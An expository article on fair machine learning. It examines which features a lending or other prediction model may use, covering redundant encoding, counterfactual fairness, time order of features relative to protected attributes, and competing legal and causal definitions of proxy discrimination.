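# Which Features May a Fair Prediction Model Use? Time Order, Proxies and Relevance as Conditions

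## Why removing the protected attribute does not settle which features are fair

Lenders, hospitals and insurers use prediction models to estimate something they do not yet know about a person, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a patient has a disease, from information they already have. Much of this information differs between races, sexes and age groups. Law and ethics restrict unequal treatment on these grounds, so whoever builds or reviews a model must decide which information it may use. Deleting the column for race, sex or age and keeping the rest, the traditional policy in US lending, does little on its own to settle which of the remaining features are fair to use.

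Suppose a lender deletes race from its loan records but keeps each applicant's postcode. In this invented example, half the applicants belong to group P, of whom 5% default, and half to group Q, of whom 10% default. They live in two equally large postcodes, North, where 90% of applicants belong to group P, and South, where 90% belong to group Q. Within each group, postcode makes no difference to default. A model that receives only the postcode will still estimate a risk of 5.5% in North (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10) and 9.5% in South. The average estimate is then 5.9% for group P and 9.1% for group Q, so 3.2 of the 5 percentage points that separated the groups remain after race is deleted. The deletion also shifts some of the burden to group P applicants in South, whose estimated risk is now nearly double their true risk.

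Race here is the **protected attribute**, written A, which means a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. *Big Data and Discrimination* gives the example of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to consider race, religion, age and certain other factors when they set credit terms. Postcode is a **feature**, written X, which means any input other than the protected attribute (statisticians say "covariate"). Default is the **target**, written Y, which means the recorded quantity that the developer trains the model to predict. The choice of target can itself disadvantage a group. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work,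 they will score lower under that definition however well they do the job.

A **blind model** is one that does not receive the protected attribute as an input. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this requirement "anti-classification" and write it as d(x) = d(x′), where d is the decision and x and x′ are any two people who differ only in the protected attribute. Computer scientists also call it "fairness through unawareness". The postcode model above meets this requirement.

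### How an attribute survives its deletion

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this failure **redundant encoding**, in which the explicit test for group membership is replaced by another test that is in practice equivalent. In its example, deleting the fields for sex and for "interested in men/women" from a Facebook profile hardly conceals that someone is gay when months or years of online activity remain. Redlining, in which lenders shut out whole neighbourhoods, is the best-known case. One feature may be enough to reveal the protected attribute. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that recovers gender from a first name. A combination of features may also reveal the attribute, even if none of them is very revealing alone. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) give browsing history as an example in *Underrepresentation, label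 bias, and proxies*.

Gillis (2022) tested how well the other variables in real loan applications predict a protected attribute. *The Input Fallacy* builds a hypothetical mortgage lender from applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, with simulated defaults because the dataset had none. The training sample held 2,000 clients with more than 40 variables each. Gillis withheld one protected attribute at a time, predicted it from the remaining variables, and measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status. Most of the variables were traditional ones in mortgage pricing, and Gillis treats the figures as a lower bound on what a lender with richer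 data could do. Deleting the ZIP code as well would not help much, because by Gillis's account an algorithm using the rest of the application recovers protected attributes better than traditional proxies such as ZIP codes do.

A model that could recover a protected attribute from other features will not necessarily use it. Gillis distinguishes two cases. Race may predict default only because it correlates with something the lender has not recorded, such as wealth. Better data on wealth then makes race unnecessary for the prediction, whether or not the model receives race as an input. Other attributes may bear directly on the target. Age, for example, plausibly affects future income and so the ability to repay, yet the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts its use. In this second case, better data only makes the excluded attribute easier to reconstruct, until models with and without it as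 an input make nearly the same predictions.

It is also easy to overstate how well other features reveal race. The textbook argument is that if many independent features each correlate slightly with race, the chance of inferring race correctly approaches one as features accumulate. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested this on the primary-care records of 5.2 million US patients who had reported their own race or ethnicity. They trained a model on first name, surname and neighbourhood, then added over 1,000 further features, including insurance plans, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is less likely than AUC to overstate performance when one group is much larger than the others. It rose from 0.933 to 0.944 when all patients were weighted equally, and from 0.585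 to 0.621 when all racial groups were. With name and neighbourhood alone, the model correctly identified only 7% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Models that used only the other features never performed as well as the one that used only name and neighbourhood.

So the independence assumption did not hold in that setting, and the number of features mattered less than whether a few of them were revealing. Results differ for other kinds of medical data. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which image models identified patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. A reviewer cannot infer the degree of redundant encoding from the number of features and has to measure it in each dataset.

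Removing the protected attribute can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. Women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit another violent crime, so a gender-neutral risk score overstates women's risk and can lead to harsher decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use gender-specific tools for this reason. Gillis gives an example from lending. Suppose ability lowers the risk of default and is equally common in all groups, but the lender sees only college attendance, and colleges discriminate against minority applicants. A model without race treats not attending college the same way for everyone, so it assigns minority borrowers a higher risk. A model that includes race can give college attendance less weight where it is a poor sign of ability, and in Gillis's simulation the two groups' estimates moved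 closer together. Gillis concludes that nobody can tell in advance whether including the attribute will narrow or widen gaps.

### The loan example as a causal graph

Correlations alone do not explain why postcode predicts default. A **causal graph** is a diagram of an explanation, with arrows that run from causes to their direct effects. Here is one with four variables.

race → postcode

race → income → default

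The arrows out of race represent how employers, landlords and banks have treated people of that race, and what their parents could pass on. A **descendant** of race is any variable that race affects, directly or through other variables, so postcode, income and default are all descendants. Income is also a **mediator**, because race affects default through it. Race is a **common cause** of postcode and income, so the two correlate even though neither affects the other. Postcode therefore predicts default even though no arrow joins them.

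Given this graph, postcode and race add nothing to the prediction once the model has an accurate income figure. If income is left out or recorded badly, the model puts weight on postcode.

This reasoning holds only if the arrows in the causal graph are right. A lender who believes that local layoffs cause residents to default would draw an arrow from postcode to default. Postcode would then be a mediator too, with some predictive value of its own. Data can rule out some graphs, but people still have to justify the one they use.

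### What the law and the group criteria examine

US law has two concepts of discrimination that bear on the choice of features. **Disparate treatment** means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, including through a deliberate proxy. Deleting the attribute avoids the most obvious form of this, which is the main reason lenders do it. **Disparate impact** occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. The US Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement held back Black employees and had little relation to job performance.

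The two doctrines can conflict. A lender that adds race to its model to narrow a gap, as in the college example, may face a claim of disparate treatment, and Gillis considers the practice legally questionable. Current credit law determines which of the two doctrines applies to a lender.

Statisticians mostly look at the prediction, written Ŷ, rather than the features used to make it. Below, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the vertical bar means "given".

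- **Independence** (Ŷ ⊥ A), also called demographic parity, requires that the distribution of predictions be the same in every group.
- **Separation** (Ŷ ⊥ A | Y), also called equalized odds, requires the same thing among people who turn out to have the same outcome.
- **Sufficiency** (Y ⊥ A | Ŷ), which Corbett-Davies and Goel call calibration, requires that people with the same predicted risk have the same rate of outcomes whatever their group.

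*Null importance* (2026) treats fairness criteria of this kind as different answers to one question, which helps explain why they disagree: in what sense should the protected attribute be irrelevant? But none of them determines which features are fair, and a model can satisfy one of them using very bad features. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores satisfy sufficiency, yet the bank can still use them to reject creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. Conversely, failing separation does not by itself show that a model uses a bad feature, because when the groups' underlying risks differ, even a model that estimates every individual's risk correctly will generally have different error rates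 between groups.

### Three questions about each feature

Someone going down a list of features therefore needs questions about the features themselves. The literature offers three main ones.

A protected attribute cannot have influenced a feature that was fixed before it, because causes come before their effects. Income, however, is determined long after race and may reflect discrimination in hiring and pay.

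A proxy is a feature that stands in for the protected attribute, but writers define the word in several incompatible ways. One common approach uses **proxy capacity**, meaning how well the protected attribute can be recovered from the feature.

*Is the feature relevant to the task?* The diploma requirement in *Griggs* did not meet this condition because the company had not shown that the job required a diploma. If it had, the resulting gap between Black and white employees would have been lawful.

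Writers describe a feature that passes their preferred test as "admissible", "legitimate", "explanatory" or "allowable", terms with overlapping but different meanings. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses causal graphs and defines admissible features as those through which the attribute's effect does not count as unfair, because of what the application requires. So an admissible feature may well be a descendant of race, and calling it admissible means that this one path of influence is permitted. "Explanatory" usually means that the feature statistically accounts for some of the gap between groups. "Legitimate" tends to refer to the law and the reasons a business can give, and "allowable" often describes a difference between groups rather than a feature.

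In practice, an institution may use its own list to decide which features are acceptable. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, writing from the lending company Upstart, cites interviews in which practitioners described keeping "green and yellow and red lists for variables". Credit scores differ between demographic groups, but they are accepted because reviewers have agreed that they should be. Calling a feature admissible is therefore not very informative without stating the rule used to admit it.

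Income is the standard example of a feature on which rules can disagree. It is a descendant of race in the graph above, so a rule that admits only what came before the attribute excludes it. Gillis makes the same point about sex. If employers discriminate against women, then women's incomes and debt-to-income ratios bring that discrimination into the price of a loan. But income is highly relevant, since borrowers repay out of it. Whether it is a proxy for race depends on the definition. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* lists income beside ZIP code and prior arrests among the variables that scholars and advocates call proxies for race because they correlate strongly with it. A definition that counts only features whose predictive value comes entirely through race would not count income as a proxy.

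In the graph, if a lender drops income to be safe but keeps postcode, postcode takes on the predictive weight that income used to carry. The lender then scores applicants much like the bank that looked only at their neighbourhood.

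## Placing each feature before or after the attribute

The best-known rule about time order comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which calls a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. The simplest way to get such predictions is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect (its non-descendants), which include every feature that predates the attribute.

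### The non-descendant rule

Kusner and colleagues start from a causal model with three parts. It has background factors U, which no observed variable causes. It has observed variables, here the attribute A and the features X. And it has one equation for each observed variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and the background factors. A predictor Ŷ is **counterfactually fair** if, for every person with features x and attribute a,

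P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. The arrow in A←a′ means that the analyst replaces the person's attribute with a′ and lets the equations run again. Both sides concern the same person, whose actual features and attribute stand after the bar.

In an invented example, a lender's causal model contains the equation income = 30 + 10A + U, in thousands of dollars, where A is 1 for group P and 0 for group Q, and U is a background factor. A borrower from group Q earns 35, so U must be 5. The analyst then sets A to 1, keeps U at 5 and recomputes income as 45. A prediction model that treats higher earners as safer will give the same borrower a lower risk after this change, so it is not counterfactually fair.

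Suppose the lender uses a feature W that is not a descendant of A. Neither the equation for W nor the equations for its ancestors contain A, so changing A does not change W. Therefore, any prediction that depends only on W, or on several such features, is the same in both worlds.

A predictor can use a descendant of the attribute and still be counterfactually fair, so the converse does not hold. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, people of one race buy red cars more often, aggressive drivers also prefer red cars, and race does not affect accidents. An insurer that prices on colour alone overcharges people of that race. In a linear model, using race as well as colour removes the overcharge, because the weight on race cancels the part of colour that race explains. Such cancellation is an exception. Other versions of the criterion deliberately permit some descendants, which requires a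 separate value judgement.

Counterfactual fairness also does not require a minimum accuracy. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the 2017 paper, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that a coin-flipping predictor meets the definition.

How much a lender can use depends on how much it will assume about causes. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels:

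- **Level 1** uses only observed non-descendants of the attribute. It requires a partial causal order and no other causal assumption.
- **Level 2** postulates hidden causes of the observed features, such as a student's knowledge, and estimates them from the data.
- **Level 3** gives each feature an exact equation, for example one with an added error term, and feeds the model the error term instead of the feature.

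Kusner and colleagues tried the levels on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades. The available features were race, sex, college grades and admission test scores. They believed that race and sex had biased both academic measures, so Level 1 left them with no features. At Level 2 they assumed that knowledge was independent of race and sex and influenced both measures and first-year grades. At Level 3 they predicted each measure from race and sex and kept the difference between the actual and predicted values. The root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake, was 0.873 for a model with every feature, 0.894 for a blind model, 0.929 at Level 2 and 0.918 at Level 3.

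The loss of accuracy was small, but Levels 2 and 3 depend on equations that data cannot confirm. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. Level 1 requires much weaker assumptions, but it may leave no features to predict with.

### What remains for attributes from birth and for later ones

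In the loan graph, postcode and income are both descendants of race, so Level 1 leaves the lender with no features to use. Collecting more features through a longer application form would not help much. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, note that many protected attributes are "assigned at conception", so every observed feature comes after them.

A feature can come after an attribute without being its effect. The central bank's interest rate on the day of the application is set after the applicant's birth, but the applicant's race does not affect it. A feature that comes before the attribute therefore passes the rule, while for a later one we still have to ask whether the attribute influenced it. It is hard to argue that race had no influence on wages, housing, schooling or arrests. The features that pass for race are mostly facts about the wider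 economy and the applicant's parents. Slightly more features pass for sex, since the parents' race and their address before the birth do not depend on the child's sex.

Far more features come before an attribute that a person acquires as an adult. If an applicant became disabled or married in 2021, their school results, 2018 salary and repayment record before 2021 all come before the attribute. Their 2023 income comes after it and may be affected by it, because disability often reduces earnings and marriage can change who works and how much.

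Some of these earlier features will have helped cause the attribute. For example, heavy manual work makes a disabling injury more likely. The rule still admits a history of manual work, because it is a cause of the attribute, not an effect. Kusner and colleagues, however, wrote that the causes of a protected attribute should typically be protected too, and gave the example of a mother's race. Later critics took this for a formal requirement. Silva replies that it never was one, accepts responsibility for the confusing paragraph, and says that what counts as protected is a value judgement that no automated procedure should make. Time order therefore doesn't settle whether a lender may hold years of manual work against a disabled applicant.

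Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic imagined a law-school applicant whose disability halves the time they have to study. Level 1 discards the applicant's grades because they came after the disability, even though good grades in those circumstances are impressive. Fawkes and colleagues feared that the stronger levels would also fail, by treating this person like an average applicant without the disability.

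Silva answers by comparing two applicants with the same grade. Suppose both have 3.2, but the disabled applicant would have had 3.6 without the disability and the other would have had 2.8 with it. A predictor that averages each person's two grades gives 3.4 to the disabled applicant and 3.0 to the other. This ranking holds whenever disability never raises a grade and the prediction rises with both grades. Silva finds another criticism more serious, which is that the disabled student may still be less likely to graduate because the obstacles continue after admission. A high prediction may then not help the student unless the institution shares the burden of failure, for example by making it easy to transfer to another programme.

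### Dating the attribute from the moment of perception

Researchers who try to measure discrimination also have few features that precede race, and some have responded by placing race later in the time order. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) defines the effect of race as the effect of a decision-maker's perception of it. Its main example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the arrested person. The arrest and the report came after the officer perceived the person's race, which may have influenced both, but before the prosecutor perceived it. An analyst who studies only the prosecutor's decision can therefore treat the arrest and the report as features that precede race, and compare people with similar files.

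The quantity of interest is

E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1],

where M = 1 restricts the average to people whom the police arrested, and Y(b) and Y(w) are the prosecutor's decisions about the same case when the prosecutor perceives the person as Black or as white. Estimating it takes two conditions. Among arrested people with the same recorded features, perceived race must be independent of how the prosecutor would decide under either perception. Gaebler and colleagues call this **subset ignorability**. There must also be **overlap**, which means that every kind of case has some chance of involving a Black arrestee and some chance of involving a white one.

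Suppose that in 60% of cases the report describes a drug sale the officer witnessed, and that prosecutors charge 80% of Black and 70% of white arrestees in those cases. In the other 40%, they charge 30% of each group. The estimated effect is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 percentage points. The estimate will be wrong if prosecutors also rely on something the analyst cannot see, such as witness statements that appear more often in one group's files.

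If officers are quicker to write "drug sale" when the person is Black, a prosecutor who simply follows the reports will show no effect of race, even though Black arrestees face more charges. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that, to isolate the prosecutor's own contribution, they leave aside discrimination that may have shaped arrests, reports and criminal records. Analysts can include more of it by choosing an earlier starting point, such as the arrest or the police stop, but none is the natural choice. Gaebler and colleagues write that even birth is not the ultimate starting point, since the race of the child's parents comes before it.

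This method is useful for checking whether a particular loan officer treats similar files differently, but much less useful for deciding what belongs in the files. Nearly everything on a loan application was settled before the officer perceives the applicant's race. A rule that counted only what comes after that perception as affected by race would therefore admit almost all of it, including wages set by discriminatory employers. And when software scores the application, no one may ever perceive the applicant's race.

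### Why coming first does not make a feature neutral

Parental income before an applicant's birth passes the non-descendant rule because the applicant's race cannot have changed it. In an invented population, 40% of one racial group and 20% of the other were born to poor parents. Among people with poor parents, 10% default, and among the rest, 5% do. A model that uses only parental income is counterfactually fair, but it predicts an average risk of 7% for the first group (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5) and 6% for the second (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5).

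A graph shows where the gap comes from.

parents' race → parental income → default

parents' race → applicant's race

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses Zhang and Bareinboim's method to split a group gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. A direct effect goes from the attribute to the outcome without a mediator, and an indirect effect passes through one, such as the applicant's own income. The spurious part, which includes the parental-income gap, comes from a common cause of the attribute and the outcome. "Spurious" is an unfortunate word, because the gap is real and discrimination against the parents may have produced it.

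*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) criticises causal methods because an analysis that traces the effects of a protected attribute can miss social conditions that correlate with the attribute but are not caused by it. The criticism is fair for the non-descendant rule, since that rule permits the parental-income model.

Whether parental income comes first also depends on which alternative history the reviewer has in mind. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask what it would mean for Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant, to be White. Bob might have been born to White parents, or his parents might themselves have been born to White parents. In the second case, the parents might well have earned more, so parental income would change with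 race. Anthis and Veitch do not try to settle which history to use. A lender that adds the parents' race to its list of protected attributes also excludes parental income, because parental income is a descendant of the parents' race.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claimed that counterfactual fairness is much the same as giving every group the same distribution of predictions. The parental-income model is also a counterexample to this claim, because it is counterfactually fair but gives groups different distributions of predictions. Silva makes the point with a graph in which the predictor uses variables that precede the attribute.

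The two criteria do coincide in narrower settings. According to a supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), they coincide if the attribute and the features together determine every background factor that the predictor uses, and if the predictor's observed inputs are independent of the attribute given those factors. Parental income violates the second condition.

Equal distributions do not guarantee counterfactual fairness either. Suppose a lender scores applicants by their rank within their own group, so that both groups have identical scores overall. Nobody knows whether an applicant at the 80th percentile of one group would have been at the same percentile in the other. Silva shows that, for normally distributed features, the answer depends on the correlation between the value a person has and the value the same person would have had in the other group, but no dataset contains both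 values.

### The objection that race is made up of its supposed effects

Dating race from birth and dating it from perception both assume that race is separate from the features, so that one can come before the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) deny this in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. For example, they say it would be odd to ask whether being Catholic causes belief in the resurrection or the belief causes someone to be Catholic, because the belief is part of what Catholicism is. They call such relations **constitutive**. A cause comes before its effect, but a constitutive relation holds at a single moment. August in the Northern Hemisphere, for instance, is in the summer but doesn't cause it. If neighbourhood or occupation partly constitutes race or sex, it can't be placed before or after that attribute.

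Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's formal argument is against **modularity**, the assumption that an analyst can change one mechanism in a causal graph and leave the others intact. The textbook example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to the competitive departments. The usual graph has an arrow from sex to choice of department, and modularity implies that sex would remain the same thing if that arrow were removed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social status, so removing the association would change the category itself.

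Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already called the counterfactual model of racial discrimination wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) later objected to dating race from perception, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They argue that a prosecutor does not perceive race at one moment and the rest of the case at another. Their evidence includes experiments in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person who pushed was Black, and more likely to categorise someone as white when that person wore high-status clothing. If race affects how a prosecutor reads the file, and the file affects how the prosecutor perceives race, then the clear sequence that Gaebler and colleagues need is at best an approximation.

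Kusner and colleagues answered an older version of the complaint, which held that race cannot be a cause because nobody can manipulate it. They regard an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower changes, some of which are feasible, such as randomising the names on job applications. Silva more bluntly calls the argument from the complexity of race an "old favorite zombie". Neither reply fully answers Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who argue that a change to race would not stay confined to one variable. Their argument does not depend on what an experimenter can physically change.

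Two recent replies address that point. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that race consists of other features but still treat it as a cause. They compare it to colour. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red. "Red" is an abstraction of crimson and scarlet, so nobody would draw an arrow between red and crimson in a single graph. Similarly, race summarises ancestry, appearance, social position and more, so it belongs in a separate, higher-level graph. The analyst specifies how the detailed features map to race. Changing race then means changing enough of those features to change the summary.

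This works only if different detailed changes that amount to the same change in race have roughly the same effect on the outcome, a condition called **causal consistency**. The condition is demanding, because changing the name on a résumé and changing the applicant's whole background may affect an employer very differently. Mossé and colleagues also grant that someone still has to make a normative judgement about which comparison matters, though their framework makes that judgement explicit.

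Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, disputes a premise that both sides had shared, that an effect of race must be defined with all else held equal. Leavitt separates membership in a racial category, which depends on actual or presumed descent, from the traits that go with membership in a given society. Someone who moves house or acquires a criminal record stays in the same racial category. A researcher can therefore hold such traits equal across races or let them differ as they do in society, and either comparison gives a well-defined causal effect.

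Suppose that prosecutors charge 60% of people arrested in a poor neighbourhood and 40% of people arrested elsewhere, whatever their race, and that 70% of Black arrests but only 20% of white arrests take place in the poor neighbourhood. Race has no effect when location is held equal, but when location is free to vary, prosecutors charge 54% of the Black people arrested and 44% of the white people, a difference of 10 points. The same choice changed the result when Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Hispanic voters, who favoured a Hispanic candidate under the within-race comparison but showed no such preference with all else equal.

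The dispute makes less difference than it might seem to someone checking a list of features. If race affects neighbourhood, neighbourhood fails the non-descendant rule. If neighbourhood is instead part of what race is, it still changes when race changes, so it cannot be treated as an independent earlier fact. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) starts from the premise that race is a social construct and similarly concludes that when the attribute changes in a comparison, the features it influences should change too. The dispute matters most to a reviewer who wants to treat neighbourhood as neutral background and measure the effect of race on its own, because that reviewer has to justify separating the two and cannot do so by time order alone.

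### Recording the order when dates are missing or features change

A feature list usually gives column names without dates. The reviewer should record when each event happened rather than when someone entered it, since a credit report from 2024 may list a default from 2017. The attribute also needs a date, and the official one is often too late. A disability certificate may follow years of illness that had already reduced the person's earnings, and couples may pool their money before the wedding. The cautious choice is the earliest date at which the attribute could have begun to affect the person.

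Features that change repeatedly have no single place in the order. Low income can damage health, poor health can lead to disability, and disability can lower income again. A causal graph cannot contain a loop, so income must be represented by several variables, one for each period. The record might look like this for an applicant who had the first symptoms in June 2019 and received a disability certificate in March 2021.

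| Feature | What the lender knows about its date | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| School results | 2004 | Before |
| Income in 2018 | Full calendar year | Before |
| Income in 2020 | After the symptoms, before the certificate | After |
| Income in 2023 | Full calendar year | After |
| Missed payments, lifetime total | Covers years on both sides | Split at June 2019, otherwise after |
| Postcode | Date of moving in unknown | Unknown |

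Running totals and credit scores are the hardest features to place because they combine information from before and after the attribute. If the lender kept neither old versions nor the underlying events, it cannot recover the earlier value and should record the feature as "after".

Undated features need a separate label. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, learn as much of the causal graph as the data and background knowledge allow, then sort features into definite descendants of the attribute, definite non-descendants and possible descendants. A strict reviewer would use only the definite non-descendants. When even this much detail is unavailable, *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* works with clusters of variables, so a reviewer might place schooling before employment without having to order every variable within each cluster.

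Zuo and colleagues also found that no feature remains merely "possible" if nothing in the graph causes the attribute, because any feature that correlates with the attribute must then be one of its effects. But this inference assumes that the data omit no common cause and that the selection of people into the dataset has not created the correlation. For example, parental income correlates with the applicant's race because of the parents' race. If the dataset does not record the parents' race, the method will wrongly list parental income among the effects of the applicant's race.

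People who never acquired the attribute also pose a difficulty, because they have no "before". If a lender uses income from 2018 for disabled applicants and last year's income for everyone else, one column holds two different measurements. The lender can avoid this by measuring everyone's income at the same point, such as age 25. But that figure will be out of date for most applicants, and for anyone whose disability began in childhood, it will still be from after the disability began.

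## Testing whether a feature stands in for the attribute

Parental income passes the time-order rule but differs between racial groups, so a reviewer still has to ask how far it stands in for race. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared definitions of a proxy from law and computer science and concluded that none is clearly the right one. Some definitions depend on a feature's association with the attribute, others on its causal position, its use inside the model or the decision-maker's intent, and each requires different evidence.

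### What a reviewer must know to apply each definition

Association requires the least, because the reviewer needs only a dataset that contains both the feature and the attribute to measure proxy capacity, for example as a correlation. But almost any interesting feature correlates at least weakly with race, and the result also depends on which population the dataset covers. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool that its developer sells worldwide, although most of its users are in Atlanta. One of its features correlates with the attribute in the United States and in Atlanta, but not in Georgia or in the world as a whole. An auditor who tries enough populations can go "proxy fishing" and flag as proxies many features that have little overall association with the attribute.

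Even a strong association need not be objectionable. A genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia is hardly using it as a substitute for race, because the allele is much more closely related to the disease than race is. Prediction may also work in only one direction. In a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, a user's sex can be inferred from their locker number, but not the reverse. Tschantz describes a definition by Datta and colleagues that requires prediction in both directions, so the changing room is a proxy for sex and the locker number is not. For someone reviewing a blind model, the direction that matters is from the feature to the attribute.

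Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a proxy by its position in the causal graph. It is a descendant of the attribute that the reviewer chooses to label as a proxy, typically because it correlates with the attribute and, in the reviewer's view, should not affect the prediction. Applying this definition takes a causal graph and a value judgement. In return, it gives a precise criterion. If Z is the proxy, a predictor Ŷ is free of **proxy discrimination** when

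P(Ŷ | do(Z = z)) = P(Ŷ | do(Z = z′))

for all values z and z′. The expression do(Z = z) means that the analyst sets the proxy to z by hand, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and lets the change run through the rest of the graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to intervene on proxies because it is easier to make sense of changing a person's name than of changing their race.

The criterion shows why deleting a proxy may not remove its influence. Suppose neighbourhood quality Z affects income X, so that X = αA + βZ + noise, and a model computes a credit score Ŷ = λ₁Z + λ₂X. Raising Z by one unit changes the score by λ₁ directly and by βλ₂ through income. These effects cancel when λ₁ = −βλ₂, which makes the score λ₂(X − βZ). If each unit of neighbourhood quality adds $2,000 to income and the model adds 3 points per $1,000 of income, a lender that deletes neighbourhood still awards 6 points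 per unit through income. To remove this influence, the lender would have to keep neighbourhood in the model with a weight of −6. Deletion is enough if the proxy affects no other feature in the model.

The calculation leaves race's direct effect on income, αA, unchanged because this criterion permits every path from the attribute that avoids the proxy. It also requires knowing β. When race affects both neighbourhood and income, an ordinary regression of income on neighbourhood gives the wrong value for β, because the estimate includes part of the effect of race.

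Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, object that many good proxies are not descendants of the attribute. For example, the religion of an applicant's parents is a good proxy for the applicant's religion, but it is a cause of that religion, not an effect. This definition also misses parental income, as the time-order rule does. They also imagine a bank whose software learns from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. The holidays depend on the applicant's religion, but the software treats them as a separate input, so a test that changes the "religion" field and checks the decision will find no effect.

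A feature may reveal a lot about the attribute and still have no influence on a particular model. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, therefore separate proxy capacity from **proxy use**. For example, photographs of faces reveal skin colour, but a face-recognition system trained on them does not necessarily use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage. To find out, a reviewer needs access to the model. They can then change one person's value of the feature, keep the other inputs fixed and see whether the prediction changes.

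This procedure can miss indirect use. In an example from Weerts and colleagues, a hiring model gives a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject, so changing only the subject on an application barely affects the score. But people who study software engineering start programming earlier, so the subject has a larger effect when the reviewer also adjusts experience to match. Making that adjustment again requires a causal graph.

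In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) look for proxy use in individual decisions by finding a minimal set of an applicant's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. In their example, based on a German credit dataset, a man named Yahya gets a good rating, and his age, savings, marital status, loan purpose and the length of his last loan are enough to guarantee it. Gender is not one of these features, but the dataset contains no single woman who borrowed to buy a car, so the explanation can apply only to men, and Sonna and Grastien count the decision as biased. Single women do buy cars, so the proxy might disappear if the lender had more records.

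A lender engages in intentional proxy discrimination if it picks a neighbourhood because of who lives there. Proving intent requires evidence that a feature list does not contain, such as internal e-mails. Tschantz points out that a lender may try to exclude a group and fail, or exclude it by accident. Fagan (2025) argues in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* that a very strong association can itself be evidence of knowledge. Suppose that, because of segregation, high school perfectly reveals race for 20% of a college's applicants. If the college knows this and could select equally well on test scores and grades, its continued use of applicants' high schools looks deliberate.

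Under European law, direct discrimination requires a very close tie between the feature and the attribute, which courts call an "inextricable link", but it does not require intent. In *James v Eastleigh*, a British case, a swimming pool admitted people free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men could lose from the rule, so it discriminated by sex even though it never mentioned sex. The EU's Court of Justice has been somewhat less strict about exact correspondence, but in *Jyske Finans* it declined to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues conclude that a statistical association is not enough for these courts, which seem to require a feature that the person would not have but for the attribute.

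### Features that reveal the attribute only together

Several features can together stand in for the attribute even when none does so alone. Weerts and colleagues describe a school that admitted only boys until a certain year and both sexes afterwards. Once enough girls have graduated, neither attendance nor age alone reveals much about a person's sex. But everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man. They call such a set of features a **complex proxy**, and a single feature that stands in for the attribute a **simple proxy**.

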